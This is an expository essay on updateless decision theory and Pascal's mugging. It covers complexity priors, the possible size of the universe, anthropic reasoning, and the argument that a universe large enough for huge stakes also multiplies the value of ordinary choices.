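# Updateless decision theory and the value of controlling many copies in a very large universe

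## The long-shot problem and the size of the universe

According to updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should choose the policy that is best by its prior beliefs and follow it wherever it applies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. In a very large universe, the same policy may apply in an enormous number of places, so that one choice determines what happens in all of them. Writers on decision theory disagree about what this implies for long shots, which offer a tiny probability of an enormous gain, because they disagree about whether control over so many places can outweigh a tiny chance that one's choice determines the fate of everything.

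The best-known long shot involves a stranger who asks a passer-by for five dollars and promises to save an unimaginable number of people in return. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, first told the story as a threat. The stranger claims to have powers from outside the simulated world they are in, and says he will use them to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless he gets the money. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, changed the threat to an offer to save lives. Both titles allude to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet, though the stranger's offer is finite. Most people would refuse, but the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty seems to favour paying.

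### Expected value and the size of a promise

That rule is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, illustrates it with a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1, so the bet is worth taking. By the same rule, lotteries and casino games are not worth playing. The rule does very well over a long run of bets.

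*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) works out the stranger's case in a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values happy days of life without upper limit and counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, which exceeds the value of the wallet. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over.

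Pascal might have looked for the flaw in the order of events. He first names one probability for any promise, and the mugger then chooses the size of the promise. Earlier in the conversation Pascal is more careful, allowing perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring back 100 livres and a much lower chance that he would bring back 20,000. A sensible probability falls as the promise grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that if it falls more slowly than the promise grows, a mugger who is refused need only name a bigger number.

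### Why a short description can outrun its own improbability

The probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence is its prior probability. One influential way of setting priors makes Occam’s razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a formula. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how likely a universal computer would be to produce a given string of data if someone fed it a random program. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the random program as a series of coin flips, each adding a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Any particular program of ℓ bits therefore comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, and each added bit halves that probability. The resulting prior for a string x, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes it, is

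M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. Short programs contribute most. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is the string’s Kolmogorov complexity.

A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of 2^−20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Ordinary evidence can overcome a prior this low. Evidence that is 1,048,576 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises it to about even odds, and observing the exact sequence of twenty coin flips provides evidence of that strength.

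The same penalty may be enough to offset the stranger's offer if he promises to save a googol lives, which is 10^100. "Magic powers" is a short phrase in English, but a full description would have to cover the laws of the outer world, the machine that simulates this one and the stranger's reasons for making the offer. That might well take more than 332 bits, and the penalty for 332 bits is 2^−332, or about 10^−100. *Pascal's Muggle* accepts this reply for a googol lives but shows that it fails for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset that many lives, the story would have to take on the order of a googol bits to describe, some 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it plainly does not.

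The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised up-arrow notation, which can express numbers far larger than a googolplex. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. A double arrow repeats the single one, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑↑4, is 3 raised to that power and has about 3.6 trillion digits. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The stranger's original threat concerned 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

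A few lines of code can compute any of these numbers, given enough time and memory, and a complexity prior depends only on the code's length. Changing a 3 to a 4 in such a program adds at most a few bits, so the prior might fall by a factor of ten while the number of lives goes from thirteen digits to trillions of digits.

Yudkowsky therefore regards the prize in Bostrom's version, 10^18 days of happiness, as too small. A sceptic can offset it with an ordinary low probability, and *Pascal's Muggle* does this by giving a random person less than 1 chance in 10^18 of being what the stranger claims to be. The prize has to grow by at least two exponentiations to outweigh the penalty from a complexity prior. Hypotheses about the familiar universe, taken at face value, don't involve prizes that large.

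The problem arises even without a stranger, because an agent that maximises expected utility (value on a numerical scale) has to add up contributions from every hypothesis, including those nobody has mentioned. For example, there could be a family of hypotheses in which five dollars saves 3↑↑n people and the nth hypothesis takes 1,000 + n bits to describe. At n = 3, the contribution is 7.6 trillion lives times a probability of 2^−1003, or roughly 10^−289 of a life. At n = 4, the number of lives has 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying by 2^−1004 removes only about 302 of them. The contribution at n = 5 is far larger still. The terms grow without limit, so their sum cannot settle on a finite value, which would require them to shrink towards zero.

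The St Petersburg gamble is an older and milder problem of a similar kind. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss, so every term adds the same amount and the expected value is infinite. The stranger's case is worse because on some hypotheses he takes the money and kills people. The sum then has ever-larger terms of both signs, so it has no total. The good and bad hypotheses would have to cancel exactly to avoid this, and nothing in the mathematics requires that they do. The stranger's choice of the word "save" is slight evidence for the good hypotheses, and even a slight difference in probability is enormous when multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives.

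*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose an agent gives positive probability to every computable environment compatible with its experience, and those probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. Then a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. To see why an unbounded one fails, take any untried action and let B(x) be the largest result that any of the first x programs returns. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Since the lower bound on the probabilities is computable, the utilities are infinitely often large enough to offset the small probabilities. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge.

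At least one part of this combination must change. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) suggests that the simplest fix may be bounded utility, a scale of value with a finite maximum; a smaller set of hypotheses is another option. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a leverage penalty, which lowers the prior of a hypothesis in proportion to how many others one could affect if it were true. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank gambles without giving them numerical expected values.

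### How large the universe may be

All the large numbers so far come from the stranger's story. Cosmology provides a different kind, because a big enough universe may contain many instances of the same choice. An instance is a place where the same decision procedure runs on the same observation. "Very large universe" can mean several things here.

The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth, has a radius of about 4 × 10^26 metres and contains some 10^80 atoms. Space continues beyond it, though nobody knows how far. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*, used data on curvature and the expansion of space to conclude with 99% confidence that the universe holds more than 251 Hubble spheres, regions comparable in size to the observable one. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a survey of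 distant galaxies and gas with measurements of the cosmic microwave background. It puts the curvature parameter at 0.0021 ± 0.0011, within about two standard deviations of zero, the value for flat space.

However, flat space need not be infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature could show whether space is infinite. Flat space has eighteen possible topologies, some of which are finite. In a three-dimensional torus, for example, a traveller who goes far enough in a straight line returns to the starting point. Searches of the microwave background have found no definitive sign of such loops, but they have ruled out only some of the candidates. An infinite universe is therefore possible but not established.

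In *Parallel Universes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2003) sorts the larger possibilities into four levels. The first consists of regions of ordinary space beyond our horizon. The second adds other "bubbles" that cosmic inflation may have produced, some with different physical constants, and the third adds the branches of quantum mechanics. The fourth is the mathematical multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically, including those with different fundamental equations. The evidence for these levels is very uneven. The fourth depends on the philosophical premise that mathematical and physical existence are the same thing. Even the first, which Tegmark considers uncontroversial, assumes that space is infinite, which Copi and colleagues treat as an open question.

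### How often a structure recurs

If space is divided into regions and coin flips determine the contents of each, a pattern that takes k bits to specify appears in about one region in 2^k. A 20-bit pattern appears in about one region in a million, and a 100-bit pattern in about one in 10^30. The expected number of copies among N regions is N/2^k, so it grows in proportion to the size of the universe, while the density of copies (their number divided by the universe's size) stays the same. In an infinite universe, every pattern with a positive density has infinitely many copies, so density is the more useful measure. Each extra bit halves the density, so small structures are vastly more common than large ones.

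Tegmark applied this kind of reasoning to people. His crude estimate puts the nearest identical copy of a given person about 10^(10^29) metres away. An identical sphere 100 light-years in radius should lie about 10^(10^91) metres away, and an identical copy of the whole observable universe about 10^(10^115) metres away. He got the last figure by counting the ways protons could be arranged in a region of that size. At temperatures below 10^8 kelvin, the region has room for about 10^115 protons, and each slot is either full or empty, so there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. One would have to search about that many regions to find a match. The distance is the cube root of that number, in units of the region's radius, but the number is so large that neither the cube root nor the choice of unit visibly changes the answer.

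The estimate assumes infinite space and an "ergodic" distribution of matter, meaning that different places in one universe show the same spread of outcomes as many universes with random beginnings would. A universe of a few hundred Hubble spheres would be far too small to contain such distances. However, Tegmark expects the nearest copy to be much closer than his figure, because planets form and species evolve by the same processes everywhere, rather than by protons being placed at random. An instance of a choice may also take far fewer bits to specify than a whole body, if it needs only the same decision procedure and observation.

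An infinite universe does not have to repeat itself. Similarly, the endless string 101001000100001…, whose runs of zeros keep getting longer, never contains two 1s in a row. Garriga and Vilenkin (2001) argued against that sort of universe in *Many worlds in one*, on the grounds that a region the size of the observable universe has only finitely many possible histories, while inflation produces infinitely many such regions. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin add in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that if the regions develop independently, every possible history occurs infinitely often with probability 1.

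In *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013) dispute that the number of possible histories is finite. A finite number requires space to come in discrete cells, for which experiments have found no evidence, and the argument for it leaves out gravity, which allows matter to reach unlimited densities. The expansion of the universe might also keep adding new possibilities. If space is continuous, there are more possible histories than planets, even with infinitely many planets, so each planet could have its own history. These are fair objections to the exact repetition of histories. Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that even two nearly identical histories have probability zero, because the histories close to any given one fill a finite part of an infinite space of configurations. That step treats all equal-sized parts of an infinite space as equally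 likely, which no probability distribution can do. A finite pattern recurs endlessly if it has the same positive chance in each of infinitely many independent regions, even if complete histories never repeat.

### Testing theories of places nobody can see

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, argue that we can test cosmological theories by ordinary Bayesian updating even if most of the universe is out of sight. A theory gains or loses credibility according to the probability it assigned to what observers see. But a cosmological theory yields only "third-person" probabilities, for states of the universe as an outsider would view them. An experimenter needs "first-person" probabilities for her own results, and a theory that predicts many copies of her doesn't specify which one she is.

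They propose that she reason as if she were a random draw from the observers who, according to the theory, share her subjective state, meaning everything she believes about herself and her surroundings. Suppose a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two such observers, only one of whom is. The expected number of these observers is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, and the expected number of heart attacks among them is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Her probability of a heart attack is therefore 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5.

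Other physicists, including James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, regard the assumption that one is typical as only one option among many. Azhar and colleagues reply that assuming typicality maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly, and that without this assumption observation could rule out almost no theory. Their treatment covers very large but finite universes. In an infinite universe, the fractions become infinity divided by infinity, and cosmologists have not agreed on a measure, a way of weighting observers that would give those fractions definite values.

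UDT concerns what an observer should do rather than what to expect, so copies matter differently than they do under a rule of this kind. Whatever one copy decides, the others decide too. *notes on can you control the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point by taking “you” to refer to an algorithm running in many parts of the universe rather than to a single body. In the case of the passer-by and the five dollars, a policy of refusing lets every instance keep the money and do whatever modest good five dollars can do. A policy of paying gives all of that up for a tiny chance that the passer-by occupies a pivotal position, one whose occupant’s choice settles the fate of a very large part of the universe.

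## How updateless decision theory counts a choice made in many places

An agent comparing a policy of refusing with a policy of paying has to add up each policy's effects everywhere it applies. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way to do this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

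Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. In this picture, the physical universe is a large program that runs S somewhere inside it, perhaps many times. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the program that calls S with X gets Y back. S should therefore find all of these calls, work out how the program would run for each possible output, and return the output with the best result.

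The agent S may not know which program describes the universe, so it keeps a list of candidates and a weight for each. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) stresses that these weights never change. The agent uses an observation to identify which of its copies face the same decision, then picks the option with the best weighted sum over all the universes that contain those copies.

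### The formula

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT*, short for "simple updateless decision theory", sets out the calculation without the programs. A decision problem starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a prior probability P(w), and a list of situations in which the agent might have to choose. An outcome function o(w, π) specifies what would happen in world w if the agent followed policy π in all these situations, and a utility function u puts a value on each outcome. The agent follows the policy that maximises

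EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. What the agent sees has no effect on P(w). It matters only because the policy may prescribe different actions for different observations.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for Dai's first version, UDT1, and a slightly different later version, UDT1.1. A UDT1 agent waits for its input and then looks for the best output for that input alone, while a UDT1.1 agent first chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2 respectively, and both win a prize if one picks A and the other picks B. Under UDT1, neither copy has a reason to prefer A to B when it considers only its own output, so they may well pick the same letter. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible mappings and chooses one of the two that win, such as A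 for 1 and B for 2. When all the instances see the same thing, as in the long-shot cases, the two versions give the same output.

### Two agents in separate rooms

The two main rival theories evaluate single actions. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results, and evidential decision theory recommends the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. These theories differ when two identical agents sit in separate rooms and each must either keep $10 or send the other $100. The agents can't communicate, and each wants only money for itself.

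A causal agent cannot affect what happens in the other room, so it treats the other agent's choice as settled. Keeping the $10 leaves it $10 better off whatever the other does. Both agents reason this way, so each ends up with $10. An evidential agent notices that if it sends the money, its double has almost certainly done the same. It values sending at $100 and keeping at $10, so it sends.

UDT also sends the money. The two agents face instances of the same choice, so any deterministic policy has the same result in both rooms. "Send" puts $100 in each room and "keep" puts $10 in each. No policy on the list produces the outcome that tempts the causal agent, in which it keeps its $10 and also receives $100.

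Evidential decision theory and UDT give different answers to counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns that the coin landed heads. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, since paying can only cost them $100. Yet, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

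In Dai's version of the calculation, the agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The UDT agent pays because it still includes the tails world in its sum after seeing heads.

Many people find this hard to accept, since the agent gives up real money for the sake of a world it knows did not come about. Choices repeated across a large universe are easier to accept because every instance is real. If a thousand instances of a choice exist on a thousand planets, an agent needs only the reasoning from the two rooms to take them into account.

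An agent that never revises its probabilities can still learn, as Dai's urn example shows. The urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers, but the UDT agent arrives at them by choosing the best policy in advance, without ever setting the probability of orders that the draws have ruled out to zero.

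### From worlds to instances

The formula becomes simpler if value adds up over instances. Suppose that world w contains N(w) instances of the choice, and that action a adds value v(a, w) at each of them regardless of what happens at the others. The part of the expected utility that depends on the choice is then

Σ P(w) × N(w) × v(a, w).

In updateless decision theory, a choice counts in each possible world in proportion to the world's prior probability, the number of instances of the choice there and the effect of each instance. Worlds with no instances add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent can ignore them. Doubling the number of instances in a world has the same effect as doubling its prior probability. A world with a prior probability of one in a billion carries as much weight as a near-certain one if it contains a billion times as many instances and each has the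 same effect.

This version of the formula works only if N(w) is finite. In an infinite universe, the agent would have to replace N(w) with the density of instances or with a weighting with a finite total.

The effects must also be separate. Fallenstein describes a case, adapted from one of Yudkowsky's, in which they are not. Omega makes a million copies of the agent and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega puts every copy in a green room. If it lands tails, Omega puts one copy in a green room and the rest in red rooms. Omega then asks the copies in green rooms how the coin landed. If they are right, humanity gets a wonderful future, and if they are wrong, Omega destroys the world.

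A copy that wakes up in a green room and updates on the colour will think that the coin almost certainly landed heads. The prior odds are 999 to 1 for tails, but the room is a million times as likely to be green if the coin lands heads, so the odds become about 1,001 to 1 for heads. Yet answering "tails" is a far better policy. It saves the world with probability 999/1,000, compared with 1/1,000 for answering "heads". Although a million copies answer if the coin lands heads, their answers together can save only one world, so that outcome doesn't count a million times.

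An updating agent can avoid the mistake by counting only its share of the result. If a million copies make the decision together, each counts a millionth of the result, and 1,001 to 1 for heads turns back into 999 to 1 for tails. In the simplified formula, N(w) is a million and v(a, w) is a millionth of the value of the world, so the two factors cancel. Having many instances therefore multiplies the value of a choice only if each instance has something of its own to gain or lose.

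In other cases the result depends on how the actions of several instances combine. The standard example is a driver who comes to two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether it is the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3, which is better than always exiting or always continuing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a general equivalence between finding the best strategy for an agent with imperfect memory and maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions. The simplified formula covers the special case in which each instance's action contributes separately.

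### Total value, average value and self-location

The simplified formula also assumes that what matters is total value. Suppose that a small universe with one instance and a large universe with 1,000 instances each have a prior probability of 1/2. Each instance may accept a bet that gains x if the universe is large and loses y if it is small. A policy of accepting gains a total of 1,000x in the large universe and loses y in the small one, so an agent that values the total should accept when 1,000x exceeds y. An agent that values the average over instances counts a gain of only x in the large universe, because each instance there gains x, so it should accept only when x exceeds y.

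The two agents have the same beliefs about the universes, yet the prices they accept differ by a factor of 1,000. Philosophers more often attribute such a difference to probability. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, has two main rules for the probability of being in a large universe. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each universe, here 1/2, and then treats herself as a random draw from the observers in it. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats herself as a random draw from all the observers who might exist. The large universe has 1,000 observers and the small one has one, so she thinks the large universe is 1,000 times as likely.

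These probabilities do not settle what to do until a decision theory says whose gains to count. An instance that counts only what its own action causes will count a single bet. An evidential agent that cares about all the instances equally will count the other 999 as well, as evidence of their choices comes with its own. The four combinations accept the bet under these conditions:

| Rule for probability | Counts its own bet only | Counts every instance's bet |
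|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | x > y | x > y/1,000 |
| Self-indication | x > y/1,000 | x > y/1,000,000 |

The bottom right-hand agent counts the thousand instances twice, first as evidence that the universe is large and then as beneficiaries. It would risk losing $100,000 in the small universe to gain $1 per instance in the large one. Anyone with the same values who had not yet learned that they existed would have rejected that policy, because it gains $1,000 or loses $100,000 with equal probability. According to *Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counting the instances in both ways leaves an agent open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The post recommends giving up anthropic probabilities and reasoning directly about decisions.

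UDT avoids the double counting because it keeps the prior probability at 1/2 and counts each instance once in the sum. Other approaches give the same threshold, as the table shows. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the approach that combines causal decision theory with a generalised form of self-indication. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that the best policy is compatible with this combination when all the dependence between decisions comes from exact copies. The paper extends their result to predictors and imperfect copies, provided that their behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If their behaviour changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make causal decision theory fit the best policy.

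### Anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes a theory that doesn't use anthropic probabilities, because agents who assign different ones can still choose the same action, and agents who assign the same ones can choose differently. The theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world, the agents' preferences, and the links between their decisions. Armstrong describes it as the anthropic version of UDT.

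Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of £c, buying every time loses c once on heads and gains 1 − c twice on tails. If Beauty values her total winnings, the policy is worth ½(−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c), or 1 − 3c/2, so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she values her average winnings per awakening, the policy is worth ½(−c) + ½(1 − c), or ½ − c, so she should pay no more than 50p.

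Both Beauties use the outsider's probability of 1/2 for tails, but an observer who saw only their purchases would conclude that the first gives tails a probability of 2/3, as self-indication recommends, and that the second gives it 1/2, as self-sampling recommends. Armstrong justifies their choices by a principle of consistency, under which Beauty can, on Sunday, commit her later selves to the policy she then thinks best. A second principle covers people who are created only after the coin toss and so have no earlier Sunday on which to commit. It requires the same decision in any two problems with identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems arose.

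Selfish agents are harder to describe than altruistic ones. Suppose 1,000 people exist if the universe is large, and only one of them, chosen at random, exists if it is small. Someone who cares only about her own body has a 1/1,000 chance of existing in the small universe to suffer the loss. She accepts the bet when x exceeds y/1,000, as an agent that values the total does. A selfish person who instead identifies with whichever psychologically identical individual exists in the small universe counts the loss in full and accepts only when x exceeds y. Armstrong calls these attitudes physical and psychological selfishness.

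The result for average value changes if other people count towards the average. If a million others live in each universe, the average gain in the large one is 1,000x/1,001,000 and the average loss in the small one is y/1,000,001. The agent then accepts when x exceeds about y/999, which is almost the rule for total value. Armstrong compares this to a familiar weakness of self-sampling, that its answers depend on which observers are included in the "reference class". His calculation keeps the number of other people fixed. If the large universe has 1,000 times as many other people as well as 1,000 times as many instances, the threshold goes back to y. An agent that values the average can therefore ignore the size of the universe if the density of instances stays the same.

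Averaging also has odd results. Suppose that an event has a probability of 1/2, and that 1,000 people will ever live if it happens but only 10 if it doesn't. A coupon that pays £1 if the event happens would then add £0.001 to the average, so its expected value is £0.0005. A coupon that pays £1 on an unrelated coin toss is worth about £0.025, or fifty times as much, because in half the cases where it pays, the population is only 10. An averager will strongly prefer the coin-toss coupon and may seem pessimistic about human survival. Armstrong, who gives the general form of this calculation, attributes the preference to a quirk of average value, since the agent has no special reason to expect an early end.

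### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to self-indication. In Armstrong's version, physicists have two equally good theories. The universe contains a trillion observers on one theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher interrupts. He argues that because he exists, the larger universe is a trillion trillion times as likely. He offers to bet at those odds and would hardly change them even if the experiment favored the smaller universe.

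Armstrong first points out that having more observers isn't enough to produce this result. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, self-indication would raise the odds of the larger universe by a factor of a trillion trillion, but any given observer there would be less likely to be the philosopher by the same factor, so the two effects would cancel. The argument needs many more philosophers in the larger universe, so Armstrong supposes that the larger universe has a trillion trillion of them and the smaller has one.

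How a philosopher should bet then depends on what he values. If he cares about the total winnings of all the philosophers, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, since betting on the larger universe pays out a trillion trillion times if he is right and costs a single stake if he is wrong. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds, but this holds only for psychological selfishness. By Armstrong's own earlier analysis, a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the altruist.

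The altruist no longer needs to be nearly certain about cosmology to make his bet. Armstrong concludes that the bet is no more counterintuitive than maximising expected utility when the utilities are very large and the probabilities very small. This offers limited reassurance to anyone who doubts that kind of reasoning, since the altruist's willingness to bet now depends on it.

Dai had analysed the problem in a similar way in 2009, using Bostrom's original numbers, under which the same decision occurs a trillion times as often in the larger universe as in the smaller one. The experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is the larger one, a power plant designed on that assumption will explode and kill someone. Since the two universes have equal prior probabilities, a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for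 every person it kills. Whether this is acceptable depends on how one weighs small benefits to many people against a great harm to one.

Dai concluded that, in general, UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. Someone whose views about probability and ethics conflict could adjust whichever they hold less firmly. Dai wavered between adjusting the ethics and adjusting the probabilities, and allowed that beliefs and values perhaps should not depend on each other so closely and the whole approach might be mistaken.

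### Has the problem only moved?

A participant in a later LessWrong discussion took something like the third view and complained that UDT mostly avoids the anthropic problem. The critic argued that some of these questions must have definite answers, because a person who goes through a long series of copying experiments will remember some results more often than others, and it should be possible to say what frequency to expect.

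Dai replied that an outsider can already list which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what further fact there was to discover. Such frequencies may also be a poor guide to action. In one of Dai's examples, an experimenter makes two copies, B and C, of a person, A. All three guess whether they are A. The experimenter copies each one who guesses correctly, and the new copy enjoys a cake. The experimenter then deletes everyone except the original A and repeats the procedure. The survivor remembers being A every time, yet guessing "not A" is the better policy because it provides two cakes per round instead of one. The critic objected that deleting observers distorts the count, and that A makes up only a third of those who learn their labels. Dai and the critic did not agree on what an observed frequency should mean.

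*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post that defends using anthropic probabilities with evidential decision theory, objects to letting values shape beliefs. How much a person cares about others in the same situation seems to have no bearing on how many of them there are. This is a reason not to adjust one's probabilities to produce the right bets. It is a weaker objection to UDT itself, in which the altruist and the averager share a prior and differ only in what they do. But UDT is a theory of action, so it can't tell someone how large the universe is, and the prior it relies on has to come from somewhere else.

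The move to ethics also leaves a difficulty about selfishness. A reader of *SUDT* pointed out that in counterfactual mugging, a person who cares only about the world he inhabits has no reason to make sacrifices for another world. Fallenstein answered that values are part of the decision problem and that a decision theory should not restrict them. Dai, in the same discussion, was less confident. Two copies of a UDT agent have the same utility function and so agree on how much each of them matters, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish human favours itself. Dai thought UDT was incompatible with this kind of selfishness and was no longer sure it handled counterfactual mugging correctly. The difficulty is less pressing for the passer-by with five dollars, insofar as the aim is to save strangers, whose lives matter equally to every copy regardless of which copy saves them.

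## The argument that ordinary stakes grow with the universe

More than five dollars may be at stake when the passer-by weighs the money against the lives of 3↑↑↑3 people. If the stranger's story could be true, a universe with room for that many people is possible. A universe that large could also contain an enormous number of people making ordinary choices, and many of those choices might be instances of the passer-by's own. An agent that follows UDT decides for all of those instances, so it should multiply the five dollars as well as the lives.

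In a LessWrong debate about unbounded utilities, one participant illustrated this point with the choice of a sandwich. If one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, then 3↑↑↑3 people could also lead normal lives and make correlated decisions about what to eat. Together, their lunch decisions would have stakes on the same scale as the pivotal decision. The other participant, who had hoped that better priors would make such enormous stakes improbable, agreed.

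A similar exchange about infinite stakes began with *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021), which argues that the value our decisions can create has an upper limit unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. A reader replied that people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem should already think their choices have infinite effects. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. One-boxers choose as though the prediction depended on their choice. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of a one-boxer, the same reasoning multiplies the difference between eating a sandwich and not eating it by infinity.

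Sandberg and Manheim hold that the universe is bounded in mass, space and time, so it cannot contain infinitely many copies of anything. Cosmology doesn't establish this, since Copi and colleagues treat the extent of space as an open question. The reader's reasoning also works in a finite universe, where the multiplier is the number of copies. *On infinite ethics* distinguishes two ways of influencing infinitely many people: causally, which would require more exotic science, and acausally, through the link between one's own choice and similar choices elsewhere.

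### Why the size of the universe cancels

Let S be the size of the universe and d the density of instances, so that the universe contains dS instances. If each instance gains u from the ordinary choice, which here means keeping five dollars, a policy of refusing is worth

dSu.

Let p be the prior probability that one of these instances occupies a pivotal position, and let v be the value at stake per unit of size. The whole universe is then at stake, with a value of Sv, so a policy of paying is worth

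pSv.

Both expressions contain S, so it cancels. Refusing is better whenever du is greater than pv, whatever the size of the universe.

Suppose a universe contains 10^12 people, and one in a million of them meets a stranger with this story. A policy of refusing then saves a million people five dollars each, for a total of $5 million. If p is 10^−20 and each life is worth $10 million, a policy of paying is worth 10^−20 × 10^12 × $10 million, or ten cents. In a universe of 10^30 people, the totals are $5 × 10^24 and $10^17, so refusing is still 50 million times better.

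An agent that counted only its own five dollars, by contrast, would refuse in the smaller universe, where it would compare $5 with ten cents, and pay in the larger one, where it would compare $5 with $10^17. The stranger's large number changes this agent's decision because the number multiplies only one side of the comparison.

Nobody knows how large the universe is, so a UDT agent has to give each possible size a prior probability P(S). If d and p are the same at every size, the advantage of refusing is

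Σ P(S) × S × (du − pv).

The last factor is the same in every term, so it alone determines whether refusing or paying is better, as long as the sum is finite.

This makes one long-running dispute about priors less important. *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, a LessWrong post, argues that a world with the resources to torture n people should have a prior of 1/n or lower. The post treats the world's complexity as proportional to n, even if the number n is easy to describe, because a program that modelled the world would have to keep track of all n parts. A commenter replied that a short program can compute the first 3↑↑↑↑3 digits of pi, which have almost no symmetry, and that another can run a simulation on every possible random input in turn. The commenter is right under the standard definition of complexity, which ignores memory. But even a prior of 1/n for worlds of size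 n would reduce the value of refusing and the value of paying by the same factor, so it would not change which is better.

The argument requires the extra instances to add to the total value. Another commenter suggested that quantum mechanics supplies such instances, since a passer-by who pays soon splits into a vast number of branches, each five dollars poorer. One reply was that the people the stranger threatens would branch too, so the threatened harm would be multiplied along with the loss. Another was that branches share a fixed total weight, so losing five dollars in each of a thousand equally weighted branches amounts to losing five dollars once. Copies on distant planets do add to the loss, at least for an agent that values the total, because each is another person with five dollars to lose.

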